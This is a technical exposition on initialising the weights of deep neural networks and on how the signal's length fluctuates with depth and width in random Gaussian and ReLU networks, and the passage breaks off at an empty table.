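$$\text{forward:}\quad \frac{200}{884}\cdot\frac{2000}{1100}\cdot\frac{200}{1100}\cdot\frac{20}{110}\approx 0.0136,$$

$$\text{backward:}\quad \frac{1568}{884}\cdot\frac{200}{1100}\cdot\frac{2000}{1100}\cdot\frac{200}{110}\approx 1.07.$$

The backward factor is 78.4 times the forward factor, as it was under the other two rules. To see why, write both as products over all the layers:

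$$\beta_L = (n_1n_2\cdots n_L)\,\sigma_1^2\cdots\sigma_L^2,\qquad \alpha_0 = (n_0n_1\cdots n_{L-1})\,\sigma_1^2\cdots\sigma_L^2.$$

The variances and the hidden widths cancel in the ratio, which leaves $\alpha_0/\beta_L = n_0/n_L$. Changing the variances therefore scales both factors equally, so both can equal 1 only if the input and output have the same width.

It is a coincidence that the compromise gives a backward factor so close to the ideal value of 1 here. The forward mean square per coordinate also changes by an overall factor of 1.07, but it varies a good deal from layer to layer, going from 1 to 1.77, 0.32, 0.59 and finally 1.07.

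The drop in the middle comes from the step from 100 to 1,000 units and back. Together these two layers multiply the signal by

$$\frac{2\cdot 1000}{1100}\cdot\frac{2\cdot 100}{1100} = \frac{40}{121}\approx 0.33$$

in both directions. Under either of the simpler rules, the pair would leave the signal as it was. In a network that alternates between 100 and 1,000 units for 20 layers, Glorot and Bengio's rule shrinks the average squared signal to about 1/64,000, forward and backward.

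The loss arises because the arithmetic mean of two unequal numbers is larger than their geometric mean, $\sqrt{n_{l-1}n_l}$. If the variance were instead set by the geometric mean, $\sigma_l^2 = 1/\sqrt{n_{l-1}n_l}$, the product would telescope as it does for the simpler rules, giving overall factors of $\sqrt{n_L/n_0}$ forward and $\sqrt{n_0/n_L}$ backward, whatever the hidden widths. The choice hardly matters in networks whose width changes slowly, since the loss is only about 0.2% for a step from 100 to 110 units and back.

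### A variant for the first and last layers

Hacohen and Weinshall keep Glorot and Bengio's rule for the inner layers and change it at the two ends:

$$\sigma_1^2 = \frac{1}{n_1},\qquad \sigma_l^2 = \frac{2}{n_{l-1}+n_l}\ \ (1<l<L),\qquad \sigma_L^2 = \frac{1}{n_{L-1}}.$$

The first layer thus follows the fan-out rule and the last layer follows the fan-in rule. Suppose the smallest hidden layer has width $m$, the other hidden widths exceed it by at most a fixed number $\Delta$, and the input and output widths stay fixed while $m$ grows. For an inner layer, the forward factor is

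$$n_l\sigma_l^2 = \frac{2n_l}{n_{l-1}+n_l} = 1+\frac{n_l-n_{l-1}}{n_l+n_{l-1}},$$

which differs from 1 by at most $\Delta/(2m)$. The same bound holds for the backward factor. The first layer's forward factor is exactly 1, and so is the last layer's backward factor. Multiplying the factors gives, for $1\le l\le L-1$,

$$E[P_l^TP_l]\approx I,\qquad E[M_lM_l^T]\approx I,$$

with errors of order $1/m$ for a fixed number of layers. Here $M_l$ is again the product of the matrices above layer $l$. The two remaining factors, $n_L/n_{L-1}$ at the output and $n_0/n_1$ at the input, affect only the full product:

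$$E[P^TP]\approx \frac{n_L}{m}\,I,\qquad E[PP^T]\approx\frac{n_0}{m}\,I.$$

Every partial product that starts at the input or ends at the output therefore preserves squared length on average, while the whole network's output is close to zero at initialisation. The earlier network with widths 784, 1,000, 1,000 and 10 and entry variance 1/1,000 is an example of this variant.

Glorot and Bengio's own rule differs from the variant in the first and last layers. If the first hidden layer is much wider than the input, $2/(n_0+n_1)$ is close to $2/n_1$, twice the variant's value. The last layer's variance is also about twice the variant's. Both families of average Gram matrices are then close to $2I$ instead of $I$.

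The variant does not keep the partial products near the identity in the five-width example, where the hidden widths are far from equal. The table gives the overall factor by which each rule so far multiplies squared length.

| Rule | Entry variance | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old uniform heuristic | $1/(3n_{l-1})$ | 0.00016 | 0.012 |
| Fan-in | $1/n_{l-1}$ | 0.0128 | 1 |
| Fan-out | $1/n_l$ | 1 | 78.4 |
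| Glorot and Bengio | $2/(n_{l-1}+n_l)$ | 0.0136 | 1.07 |
| Hacohen and Weinshall | changed at both ends | 0.033 | 2.6 |
| Geometric mean | $1/\sqrt{n_{l-1}n_l}$ | 0.113 | 8.85 |

Hacohen and Weinshall tested their variant on linear networks whose single hidden layer was much wider than the input and output. They trained ten networks to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, once with each initialisation. The variant converged faster on both training and test images and reached the same final accuracy.

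This evidence is thin because it covers only one task with two classes, and a network with a single hidden layer has no inner matrices, so the test does not measure the effect of depth. The theory of the average Gram matrix does not explain the speed-up either. In such a network, a gradient step on $W_1$ moves the end-to-end matrix in proportion to $W_2W_2^T$, and a step on $W_2$ moves it in proportion to $W_1^TW_1$. Both products are about twice as large under Glorot and Bengio's rule, so with equal step sizes their networks should at first learn about twice as fast as the variant, which is the opposite of the observed result. The variant's advantage may come from its smaller random output at the start, which training has to undo, but the experiment does not separate the two effects.

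### The factor of 2 for ReLU

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the linear approximation behind Glorot and Bengio's rule fails for it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, worked out the correction. If the weights have a distribution symmetric about zero, each coordinate of $W_lh_{l-1}$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. Setting the negative ones to zero removes half of the mean square on average, and doubling the variance restores it:

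$$\sigma_l^2 = \frac{2}{n_{l-1}}\quad\text{(forward)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sigma_l^2=\frac{2}{n_l}\quad\text{(backward)}.$$

"Delving Deep into Rectifiers" also covers activation functions that multiply negative inputs by a slope $a$ instead of setting them to zero. These functions keep a fraction $(1+a^2)/2$ of the mean square, so the entry variance that preserves the signal in the forward pass becomes $2/((1+a^2)n_{l-1})$. Setting $a=0$ gives ReLU, and $a=1$ gives the linear network and the fan-in rule.

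He and colleagues saw no need to compromise between the forward and backward directions. If the entry variances preserve the backward signal's variance exactly, the forward product telescopes to a ratio of two widths, which does not grow with depth. All their models converged whether the variances were set for the forward or the backward signal. Their argument seems the better one, because a change of step size can largely absorb a fixed factor such as 78.4, whereas the averaged rule can lose a constant fraction of the signal at every change of width.

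Their experiments compared the new variance with the fan-in rule without the factor of 2, which makes the signal too short by a factor of $\sqrt2$ per layer. The signal then has roughly 1/2,000 of its intended length after 22 layers and 1/33,000 after 30. The 22-layer network trained with either variance, though its error began to fall earlier with the new one. The 30-layer network trained with the new variance but stalled completely without the factor of 2.

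A 14-layer network reached almost the same error with the factor (33.8%) as without it (33.9%). A 30-layer network trained only with the factor, and its error of 38.6% was higher than that of the 14-layer network.

### How small errors compound

If every layer's variance is too large by the same fraction $\varepsilon$, the errors compound, and the average squared signal after $L$ layers is too large by a factor of $(1+\varepsilon)^L\approx e^{\varepsilon L}$. Keeping this factor below 2 requires $\varepsilon$ below about $0.69/L$, or 0.7% for 100 layers. An error in a single layer does not compound. He et al. used this fact to simplify their rule by including the factor of 2 in the first layer, which does not need it because no ReLU has been applied to the raw input.

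Errors of several per cent are easy to make. If a program redraws every Gaussian weight more than two standard deviations from zero, it affects fewer than 5% of the draws but lowers the variance by 23%. After 50 layers, the average squared signal is about 0.000003 times its intended value.

Researchers had often drawn weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 whatever the width, and the team behind VGG, a well-known family of image networks, reported that its deeper models then failed to converge. The team worked around this by training a shallower network first and using its weights to start the deeper one. He and colleagues calculated that the correct standard deviations lie between 0.021 and 0.059 for a VGG model with ten convolutional layers, in which each unit connects only to a small patch of the neighbouring layer. With a standard deviation of 0.01, each layer therefore shrinks the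 backward signal by a factor of two to six, and by the second layer the signal has about 1/17,000 of its proper size.

An exact entry variance preserves the signal's size only on average. Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026) show in *Optimal Initialization in Depth* that a typical signal still shrinks in deep, narrow networks initialised with He and colleagues' variance.

### Current practice

According to *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023), the vast majority of deep learning systems set the entry variance by Glorot and Bengio's rule, He and colleagues' rule or the plain fan-in rule, and use the same step size for all layers.

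Software defaults can differ from all three. The standard linear layer in PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, draws its weights uniformly between $\pm1/\sqrt{n_{l-1}}$, the heuristic that Glorot and Bengio set out to replace. In a deep linear network built from such layers, each layer reduces the signal's mean square per coordinate to a third of its previous value, which leaves about 1/59,000 after ten layers. By default the library also adds a random constant, called a bias, to each output coordinate. This keeps the signal from vanishing, but the part that depends on the input still vanishes.

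Newer work questions the aim of preserving the average in every layer, because the average describes an input unrelated to the weights, and training makes the two related. Consider a last layer with 1,000 inputs and ten outputs under the fan-in rule. An unrelated input whose coordinates have mean square 1 gives outputs with mean square 1. But the largest singular value of this matrix is about $(\sqrt{1000}+\sqrt{10})/\sqrt{1000} = 1.1$. If training aligns the input with the corresponding singular vector, the squared output length becomes about $1.21\times 1000 = 1{,}210$, which is 121 per coordinate. This increase is larger for wider hidden layers.

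Yang and colleagues therefore set the largest singular value of each matrix, instead of the average, and ask that it scale like $\sqrt{n_l/n_{l-1}}$. For independent Gaussian weights this means

$$\sigma_l^2 \;\propto\; \frac{1}{n_{l-1}}\,\min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}}\Big).$$

The constant of proportionality does not depend on the widths. The variance follows the fan-in rule unless the layer narrows, in which case it is smaller. With the constant set to 1, the last layer in the example has variance 1/100,000 instead of 1/1,000. The output then starts with a mean square of 0.01 per coordinate and can grow to about 1.2 as the input aligns with the matrix.

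For networks whose hidden layers all have width $n$, this recovers maximal update parametrisation. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (Pethick, Antonakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) states it for plain gradient descent, with entry variances of $1/n_0$ for the first layer, $1/n$ for the hidden layers and $1/n^2$ for the last. The first layer's step size grows in proportion to $n$, and the last layer's shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The main practical benefit is that a step size tuned on a narrow network also works on a wide one. With the usual scaling, widening a network can make it worse. Pethick and colleagues cite a test on Mamba, an architecture for processing sequences, in which performance declined beyond a certain width even with the best step size for each network.

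Yang and colleagues compared maximal update parametrisation with a scheme that uses the fan-in rule in every layer and step sizes that shrink with the width. They trained ReLU networks with three weight matrices and hidden widths from 16 to 4,096 on 200 small photographs. Under maximal update parametrisation, training changed the hidden signal by about the same proportion at every width. Under the other scheme, the change shrank like $1/\sqrt n$. The two schemes differ in their step sizes as well as in the last layer's variance, so the experiment does not isolate the variance's effect.

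## One input through a wide and deep Gaussian network

A well-chosen entry variance keeps the average squared length of the signal constant over random networks. For Gaussian weights and one fixed input, the exact distribution of the squared output length is known at every width and depth, so one can calculate how far a single network is likely to be from the average.

### A product of chi-squared variables

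Let $u$ be a fixed vector and $W$ a matrix with $n$ rows, whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Each coordinate of $Wu$ is a sum of independent Gaussians, so it is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2\|u\|^2$. The coordinates are independent because each uses a different row of $W$. The squared length $\|Wu\|^2$ is therefore $\sigma^2\|u\|^2$ times the sum of the squares of $n$ independent standard Gaussians. This sum is a chi-squared variable with $n$ degrees of freedom, written $\chi^2_n$, which has mean $n$ and variance $2n$.

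Relative to its average, the squared length after one layer is thus $\chi^2_n/n$, whatever the direction of $u$. In a deep linear network this means that each layer's factor has the same distribution for every signal arriving from below, so the factors of different layers are independent. Hanin and Nica give the resulting formula for the whole network:

$$Z = \frac{\|Px\|^2}{\beta_L\|x\|^2}\;\overset{d}{=}\;\prod_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\chi^2_{n_l}}{n_l},$$

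where the sign $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same distribution, and $\beta_L$ is the factor in the average Gram matrix. Under the fan-out rule $\beta_L=1$, so $Z$ is the squared output length for an input of length 1. Under the fan-in rule, $Z$ compares the mean square per coordinate at the output with that at the input.

The entry variances affect only $\beta_L$. They set the scale of the output, but how much $Z$ varies from one network to the next depends only on the widths.

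Each factor has mean 1, so $Z$ has mean 1 at every depth. The average square of a factor is $(n^2+2n)/n^2 = 1+2/n$, and for independent factors the average squares multiply. The relative variance of the squared output length is therefore

$$\prod_{l=1}^{L}\Big(1+\frac{2}{n_l}\Big)-1.$$

With all widths equal to 100, the variance of the squared length divided by the square of its mean is 0.02 for one layer, $1.02^{10}-1\approx 0.22$ for ten layers and $1.02^{100}-1\approx 6.2$ for a hundred. At depth 100, the standard deviation of the squared length is therefore about 2.5 times its mean.

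The formula includes the output width but not the input width. For the earlier network with widths 784, 1,000, 1,000 and 10, the relative variance is $1.002^2\times 1.2-1\approx 0.20$, and nearly all of it comes from having only ten outputs. For a fixed vector sent backward through the same network, the input width replaces the output width in the formula, and the relative variance at the input is only about 0.007.

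### Narrow layers count most

Ten layers of width 1,000 give a relative variance of $1.002^{10}-1\approx 0.02$. If one of these layers narrows to 5 units, its factor changes from 1.002 to 1.4, and the relative variance rises to $1.002^9\times 1.4-1\approx 0.43$. The narrow layer has the same effect as about 168 layers of width 1,000. Its position makes no difference, because the factors can be multiplied in any order. Widening the other nine layers cannot bring the relative variance below 0.4.

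For wide layers $\ln(1+2/n)$ is close to $2/n$, so the relative variance is approximately

$$\exp\Big(2\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac1{n_l}\Big)-1.$$

The governing quantity is the sum of the reciprocal widths, which equals the depth-to-width ratio $L/n$ when all widths are equal. The approximation is accurate for 100 layers of width 100, where it gives 6.4 instead of 6.2. It is less accurate for the bottleneck, where it gives 0.52 instead of 0.43, because a width of 5 is not large.

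Because the widths enter as reciprocals, making them uneven while keeping the same average increases the relative variance. Ten layers that alternate between 100 and 1,900 units have the same average width as ten layers of 1,000, but their relative variance is 0.11 instead of 0.02, about the same as for ten layers of width 190. The same sum of reciprocals governs the gradients in ReLU networks, and Hanin concludes that equal widths are best there for a given depth and total number of hidden units.

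### The log-normal limit

The relative variance does not give the probability of a particular output length. For that it helps to take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum of independent terms. Write one layer's factor as $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $2/n$. For a wide layer $\varepsilon$ is small, and

$$\ln(1+\varepsilon)\approx \varepsilon-\tfrac12\varepsilon^2.$$

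This has mean $-1/n$ and variance $2/n$, to leading order. After $L$ layers of width $n$, the logarithm of $Z$ has mean about $-L/n$ and variance about $2L/n$. It is a sum of many small independent terms, so it is close to normal by the central limit theorem. Its mean is minus half its variance, which is the relation that keeps the average of $Z$ at 1.

A variable whose logarithm is normal is called log-normal. Hanin and Nica proved that the log-normal approximation holds far beyond Gaussian weights. Their theorem covers independent entries with a distribution that is symmetric about zero, has finite moments of every order and gives no single value a positive probability. When depth and width grow together,

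$$\ln Z\approx \mathcal N\big(-\tfrac12\beta,\ \beta\big),$$

a normal variable with mean $-\beta/2$ and variance $\beta$. This $\beta$, without a subscript, is unrelated to the scale factor $\beta_L$. Apart from a small correction for non-Gaussian weights,

$$\beta = 2\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{n_l}\ \ \text{(linear)},\qquad \beta = 5\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{n_l}\ \ \text{(ReLU)}.$$

The 2 for linear layers and the 5 for ReLU layers are both variances of a normalised squared coordinate. In a linear layer, this coordinate is $y^2$, where $y$ is a standard Gaussian. Its mean is 1 and its mean square is 3, so its variance is 2. In a ReLU layer with doubled entry variance, the squared coordinate is $2y^2$ with probability 1/2 and zero otherwise. Its mean is still 1, but its mean square is $\tfrac12\cdot 4\cdot 3=6$, so its variance is 5. A hundred ReLU layers of width 100 have a relative variance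 of about 130, compared with 6.2 for linear layers.

The table shows the squared output length in linear networks of width 100, relative to its average of 1. The relative variances are exact, and the other columns use the log-normal approximation.

| Depth | $\beta$ | Relative variance | Typical value | Middle 90% of draws | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.9 | 41% |
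| 50 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.61 | 0.12 to 3.1 | 31% |
| 100 | 2 | 6.2 | 0.37 | 0.036 to 3.8 | 24% |
| 200 | 4 | 51 | 0.14 | 0.005 to 3.6 | 16% |

Between depths 50 and 200, the lower end of the 90% range falls by a factor of more than 20, while the upper end hardly moves. The relative variance grows because of draws outside this range. At depth 100, half of the average of $Z^2$ comes from the about one in 430 networks with $Z$ above 20. An estimate of the relative variance from a hundred random networks would therefore usually be much too low.

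*Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) treats this process as a random walk of the logarithm and extends it to smooth nonlinear functions such as tanh. The backward signal follows the same walk. In tanh networks of width 64, with variances that would preserve the signal at infinite width, the median squared gradient fell to 8% of its starting value over 96 layers. The log-normal formula gives $e^{-96/64}$, or about 22%, for a linear network of that size.

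### How good is the approximation?

Hanin and Nica bound the largest difference between the cumulative probabilities of $\ln Z$ and those of the normal distribution. As long as $\beta$ stays within a fixed range, the difference is at most a constant times

$$\Big(\sum_{l}\frac1{n_l^2}\Big)^{1/5}.$$

For equal widths and a fixed depth-to-width ratio, the bound shrinks like $n^{-1/5}$, so the network must be 32 times as wide and 32 times as deep to halve it. For a hundred layers of width 100, the bound is 0.4 times an unspecified constant, which guarantees very little.

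The approximation is much better than this, at least for Gaussian weights. Known formulas for the mean, variance and skewness of $\ln\chi^2_n$ give an actual difference of about 0.002 for a hundred layers of width 100. The exponent is weak because the method of proof is general.

### Two proofs

Hanin and Nica's first proof works by counting paths through the network. Nica (2019) illustrates it step by step in *Deep Neural Nets and Products of Random Matrices*. Each coordinate of $Px$ is a sum over paths from the inputs, so the squared output length is a sum over pairs of paths that end at the same output unit. Squaring this again gives a sum over groups of four paths.

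A group of four contributes to the average only if every weight in it occurs an even number of times. The paths must therefore travel in two pairs. Each pair can be treated as a walker that picks a unit at random in every layer, and the two walkers land on the same unit of layer $l$ with probability $1/n_l$. If they land on different units, the layer contributes a factor of 1. If they meet, the four paths can form pairs in three ways, and the layer contributes a factor of 3. For Gaussian weights this gives

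$$E[Z^2]=\prod_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\Big(1-\frac1{n_l}\Big)\cdot 1+\frac{1}{n_l}\cdot 3\Big]=\prod_{l=1}^{L}\Big(1+\frac{2}{n_l}\Big),$$

in agreement with the chi-squared formula. With ReLU, two walkers on separate units need both units to be active, whereas walkers on the same unit need only one. This doubles the factor for a meeting from 3 to 6, and $1+2/n_l$ becomes $1+5/n_l$.

The average of $Z^k$ involves $k$ walkers, which form $k(k-1)/2$ pairs that can meet. Meetings of three or more walkers at once are rare in wide layers, so the average is close to $e^{k(k-1)\beta/2}$, the $k$-th moment of the log-normal variable. The argument requires $k(k-1)/2$ to be smaller than the narrowest width. At any finite width, high enough moments deviate from the log-normal values.

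Even matching every moment does not identify the distribution, because other distributions have exactly the same moments as the log-normal. This limitation affects *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021), which proves that the moments of a single output converge when depth grows in proportion to width. For the distribution itself, the paper relies on simulations, which closely match the predicted limit.

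Hanin and Nica close the gap with a separate proof, which works with the logarithm:

$$\ln\|h_L\|^2=\ln\|h_0\|^2+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\ln\frac{\|h_l\|^2}{\|h_{l-1}\|^2}.$$

With Gaussian weights, the terms are independent and the ordinary central limit theorem applies. With other weights, the distribution of each term depends slightly on the direction of the incoming signal, so the terms are not independent. The proof therefore subtracts from each term its average given all the earlier layers. These averages add up to about $-\beta/2$, and the remaining terms form a martingale difference sequence, meaning that each has mean zero whatever happened in the earlier layers. A central limit theorem holds for such sequences if no single term dominates and the total variance is nearly the same in every draw. The exponent 1/5 in the error bound comes from this theorem.

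All the units in a ReLU layer can output zero at once, which makes the signal zero and its logarithm undefined. This happens with probability $2^{-n}$ in a layer of width $n$, which is about 3% at width 5 and negligible at width 100.

### Where the shape of the weight distribution matters

The relative variance, unlike the average Gram matrix, also depends on the kurtosis $\kappa$ of the weights, which equals 3 for a Gaussian distribution.

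Scale the weights to have variance 1, so that $\kappa$ is their average fourth power. Let $u$ have length 1, and consider one coordinate $y=\sum_i w_iu_i$. When one expands $y^4$ and averages, the only surviving terms are those in which each weight occurs an even number of times. They give

$$E[y^4]=3\sum_{i\neq j}u_i^2u_j^2+\kappa\sum_i u_i^4=3+(\kappa-3)\sum_iu_i^4.$$

Averaging $n$ independent squared coordinates then gives a relative variance for the layer of

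$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[2+(\kappa-3)\sum_i u_i^4\Big].$$

The sum $\sum_i u_i^4$ measures how concentrated the incoming signal is. It equals 1 if the signal has a single nonzero coordinate and $1/m$ if all $m$ coordinates have the same size.

In the first layer the incoming signal is the input, which can be concentrated. After that, the signal is spread over many random coordinates. In wide layers these coordinates are nearly Gaussian, so the sum is about $3/n$. Each later layer then adds only about $3(\kappa-3)/n^2$ to the relative variance, which is smaller than the main term $2/n$ by a factor of order $n$. To leading order the kurtosis therefore enters only once:

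$$\beta=2\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac1{n_l}+\frac{\kappa-3}{n_1}\sum_i u_i^4 .$$

Path counting gives the same answer. The kurtosis matters only when both walkers use the same weight, which requires them to occupy the same unit in two successive layers. Between hidden layers this has probability $1/(n_{l-1}n_l)$. At the input, however, each walker starts at coordinate $i$ with probability $u_i^2$, so they start together with probability $\sum_iu_i^4$.

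The correction is usually small. With ten layers of width 100 and weights from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian and a kurtosis of 6, $\beta$ is 0.23 instead of 0.20 for an input with one nonzero coordinate. For an image of 784 equally bright pixels, the change is negligible. Weights that take only two opposite values have a kurtosis of 1, and for an input with one nonzero coordinate the correction cancels the first layer's contribution. This is why a single layer of such weights always preserved the length of $(1,0)$ in the earlier example of width 2.

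The leading-order approximation requires a width much larger than the kurtosis. For example, weights that are zero 99% of the time and $\pm10$ standard deviations otherwise have a kurtosis of 100. At width 100, each unit then has on average one nonzero incoming weight, so the signal never spreads out and the corrections in later layers are no longer small.

### Single outputs and gradients

Roberts and Yaida instead derive the relative variance from the average product of four signals in a layer, which physicists call a four-point correlator. For Gaussian weights, Wick's theorem gives three pairings of the four weights. Each pairing leaves the same sum over the previous layer, and this sum multiplies the correlator by $1+2/n_l$ from layer $l$ to layer $l+1$.

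Their calculation explains why averaging over the units of a wide layer does not remove the fluctuations. All the units in a layer receive the same incoming signal, so when that signal is unusually long, their outputs all tend to be large in magnitude. The squared signals of different units therefore become more correlated with depth. At width 100, their correlation is zero in the first layer, 0.08 in the tenth and 0.30 in the hundredth, and it approaches 1/3 in deeper layers. If the squared signals were independent, the relative variance of their mean would be about $2/n$ at every depth, as long as the signals stayed nearly Gaussian.

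A single output is a Gaussian number multiplied by the random length of the signal in the last hidden layer. Its kurtosis is therefore

$$3\prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\Big(1+\frac2{n_l}\Big),$$

which is about 21 for a hundred layers of width 100. Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, simulated the effect in ReLU networks of the same width, with almost 17 million samples for each depth. The departure from a Gaussian distribution is already visible at layers 2, 4 and 8, where their formula gives kurtoses of 3.3, 3.6 and 4.4.

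They multiply the Gaussian density by a polynomial that corrects the fourth moment, and prove that for a fixed depth this reduces the error from order $1/n$ to order $1/n^2$. The method suits shallow networks, because for a single output the corrected density becomes negative near $\pm\sqrt3$ standard deviations once the kurtosis exceeds 7. In linear networks of width 100 this happens after about 43 layers, and the log-normal description is then better.

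Gradients fluctuate in the same way. Hanin studied the derivative of one output with respect to one input in a random ReLU network. The average square of this derivative is $1/n_0$ at every depth. Its average fourth power is bounded below and above by exponentials in $S$, the sum of the reciprocal hidden widths. For Gaussian weights, the lower bound grows like $e^{S/2}$ and the upper bound like $e^{18S}$. Hanin and Nica later identified the true rate as $e^{5S}$. At $S=1$, the exponential is 1.6 for the lower bound, 66 million for the upper bound and 148 for the true rate.

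Hanin shows that choosing a separate step size for each random network is not enough to deal with such fluctuations, because the squared derivatives also vary widely within a single network. The average of this internal variance is also exponential in $S$. For a family of ever deeper networks, the fluctuations stay bounded exactly when the reciprocal widths have a finite sum.

The linear formula illustrates this condition. If layer $l$ has $100\,l^2$ units, the relative variance stays below 0.034 at any depth. If it has $100\,l$ units, the relative variance grows without limit, but is still only about 0.33 after a million layers.

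As evidence that the sum of reciprocal widths matters for training, Hanin reproduces an experiment by Hanin and David Rolnick on handwritten digits. They trained networks of many shapes, 100 times each, and recorded how many passes through the data each needed to reach 20% accuracy. The sum predicted this number well. Guessing among ten digits gives about 10% accuracy, so the experiment covers only the very start of training.

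Roberts and Yaida argue that networks of infinite width, where the fluctuations vanish, cannot learn new internal representations of the data, and that the best depth-to-width ratio is therefore small but not zero. The calculation at initialisation supports only the claim that the ratio should be small, because the benefit of a nonzero ratio depends on what happens during training.

### The order of the limits

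Theorists often simplify a network by letting its width or depth go to infinity. For a plain deep linear network, the answer depends on which goes first. The relative variance of the squared output length shows why:

| Width | Depth 100 | Depth 1,000 | Depth 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.2 | $4\times10^{8}$ | $10^{86}$ |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 6.4 | $5\times10^{8}$ |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.22 | 6.4 |

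The relative variance tends to zero down each column, where the width grows at a fixed depth, and to infinity along each row, where the depth grows at a fixed width. Along the diagonal, where depth and width grow in proportion, it converges to $e^2-1\approx 6.4$.

If the width goes to infinity first, every chi-squared factor becomes 1, so $\ln Z$ is zero at every depth. Roberts and Yaida point out that the outputs then have the same distribution as those of a single random layer, so depth has no effect. If the depth goes to infinity first, $\ln Z$ tends to minus infinity, because each layer lowers it on average. (Hanin and Nica's text has plus infinity here, which is a sign error.) $\ln Z$ has a nontrivial limit only when both grow at a fixed ratio $r=L/n$, and that limit is a normal distribution with mean $-r$ and variance $2r$.

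Which limit describes a real network depends on $r$, its ratio of depth to width. With ten layers of width 1,000, $r$ is 0.01, and the squared length varies around its infinite-width value with a standard deviation of about 14%. With a hundred layers of the same width, $r$ is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 47%.

The order in which width and depth go to infinity also affects the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a small gradient step changes a network's outputs. If width goes to infinity first, the kernel is the same for every random draw of the weights. In plain networks, it remains random if width and depth grow together, as *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes. For general networks, *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) describes the joint limit as largely open. The log-normal results concern activation functions such as the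 identity and ReLU, for which doubling the input doubles the output.

The overall distribution of the singular values, by contrast, approaches the same limit after rescaling whether width or depth goes to infinity first, an earlier result restated in *Global Universality of Singular Values in Products of Many Large Random Matrices* (2025). This is compatible with the behaviour of a single output because the rescaling involves an $L$-th root, which divides logarithms by $L$. For a hundred layers of width 100, the standard deviation of $\ln Z$ is 1.4. Dividing by 100 reduces it to 0.014, which is too small to affect the overall shape of the distribution.

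## Narrow networks of great depth: the typical signal shrinks

At critical scaling, if the width stays fixed while the depth grows, the signal tends to zero in almost every network, although its average squared length across networks stays constant.

### Why a product with mean one shrinks

In the earlier example, each layer multiplies the length by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The logarithm of the length then changes by $+0.0953$ or $-0.1054$, so it falls by 0.0050 per layer on average. After $L$ layers the average total fall is about $0.005L$, while the random fluctuation around it grows only like $\sqrt L$, so for large enough $L$ the fall is larger than the typical fluctuation.

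The mean stays at 1 because long signals contribute more to it. Weighting each draw by its final length raises the probability of a growing layer from 0.5 to 0.55. After 1,000 layers, the draws that contribute most to the mean therefore have about 550 growing layers and lengths around 150. Only about one draw in 1,150 has at least 550 growing layers, but these draws account for half of the mean.

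The argument works for any positive random factor with mean 1. The logarithm is concave, so the average logarithm of the factor is less than the logarithm of its average, log 1 = 0, unless the factor is constant.

### The law of large numbers for matrices

With matrices, a layer's effect on the signal's length can depend on the signal's direction, which depends on the earlier layers. The factors by which the layers scale the length therefore need not be independent, so the ordinary law of large numbers does not apply directly. Hillel Furstenberg and Harry Kesten found the matrix version of the law while they were instructors at Princeton in 1958–59. According to *Harry Kesten (1931-2019), a personal and scientific tribute* (2020), they set out to extend Richard Bellman's 1954 results on products of random $2\times2$ matrices.

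Write $\|P_L\|$ for the largest singular value of the product of $L$ layers. For independent, identically distributed invertible layers, *Lyapunov exponent and variance in the CLT for products of random matrices* (2018) states the theorem as follows. If $E[\ln^+\|W_1\|]$ is finite, then with probability one

$$\lim_{L\to\infty}\frac1L\ln\|P_L\| = \lambda .$$

Here $\ln^+$ is the logarithm with its negative values replaced by zero, so the condition only rules out distributions that produce very large layers too often. $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. The survey *Harry Kesten's work in probability theory* (2020) gives a more general version that allows the layers to depend on one another if the sequence is stationary and ergodic. Roughly, this means that its statistics are the same at every depth and that averages along one long sequence equal averages over draws.

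The exponent $\lambda$ is also the greatest lower bound of $\frac1m E\ln\|P_m\|$ over all depths $m$ (*Precise Large Deviation Results for Products of Random Matrices*, 2014), so the value of this expression at any finite depth is an upper bound on $\lambda$.

The theorem concerns the largest singular value, but a particular signal can grow more slowly than that value or even shrink. If every layer multiplies the first coordinate by 1.1 and the second by 0.9, then $\lambda=\ln 1.1$, but a signal along the second coordinate shrinks. Under further assumptions, the law also holds for the length of a vector. For square Gaussian layers, for example, the length of any nonzero input behaves roughly like $e^{\lambda L}$, so the signal explodes if $\lambda$ is positive and vanishes if it is negative.

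### The drift for Gaussian layers

The exponent is easy to compute for Gaussian layers because each layer multiplies the signal's squared length by an independent chi-squared factor, whatever the signal's direction. At critical scaling this factor is $\chi^2_n/n$. The ordinary law of large numbers applies to its logarithm, so computing the exponent only requires the logarithm's mean.

Half of a chi-squared variable, $G=\chi^2_n/2$, has a gamma distribution, for which

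$$E[G^s]=\frac{\Gamma(n/2+s)}{\Gamma(n/2)}.$$

The derivative of the left side at $s=0$ is $E[\ln G]$. The derivative of the right side is $\Gamma'(n/2)/\Gamma(n/2)$, which is the digamma function $\psi(n/2)$. Since $\chi^2_n/n = G/(n/2)$, the average change in the log squared length per layer, or drift, is

$$2\lambda=\psi\!\left(\frac n2\right)-\ln\frac n2\;\approx\;-\frac1n-\frac1{3n^2}.$$

At width 10, $\psi(5)=1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14-0.5772=1.5061$ and $\ln5=1.6094$, so the drift is $-0.1033$. Each layer adds a variance of $\psi'(n/2)$ to the log squared length, which is close to $2/n$ for wide layers.

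| Width | Drift per layer | Variance per layer | Typical squared length after 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
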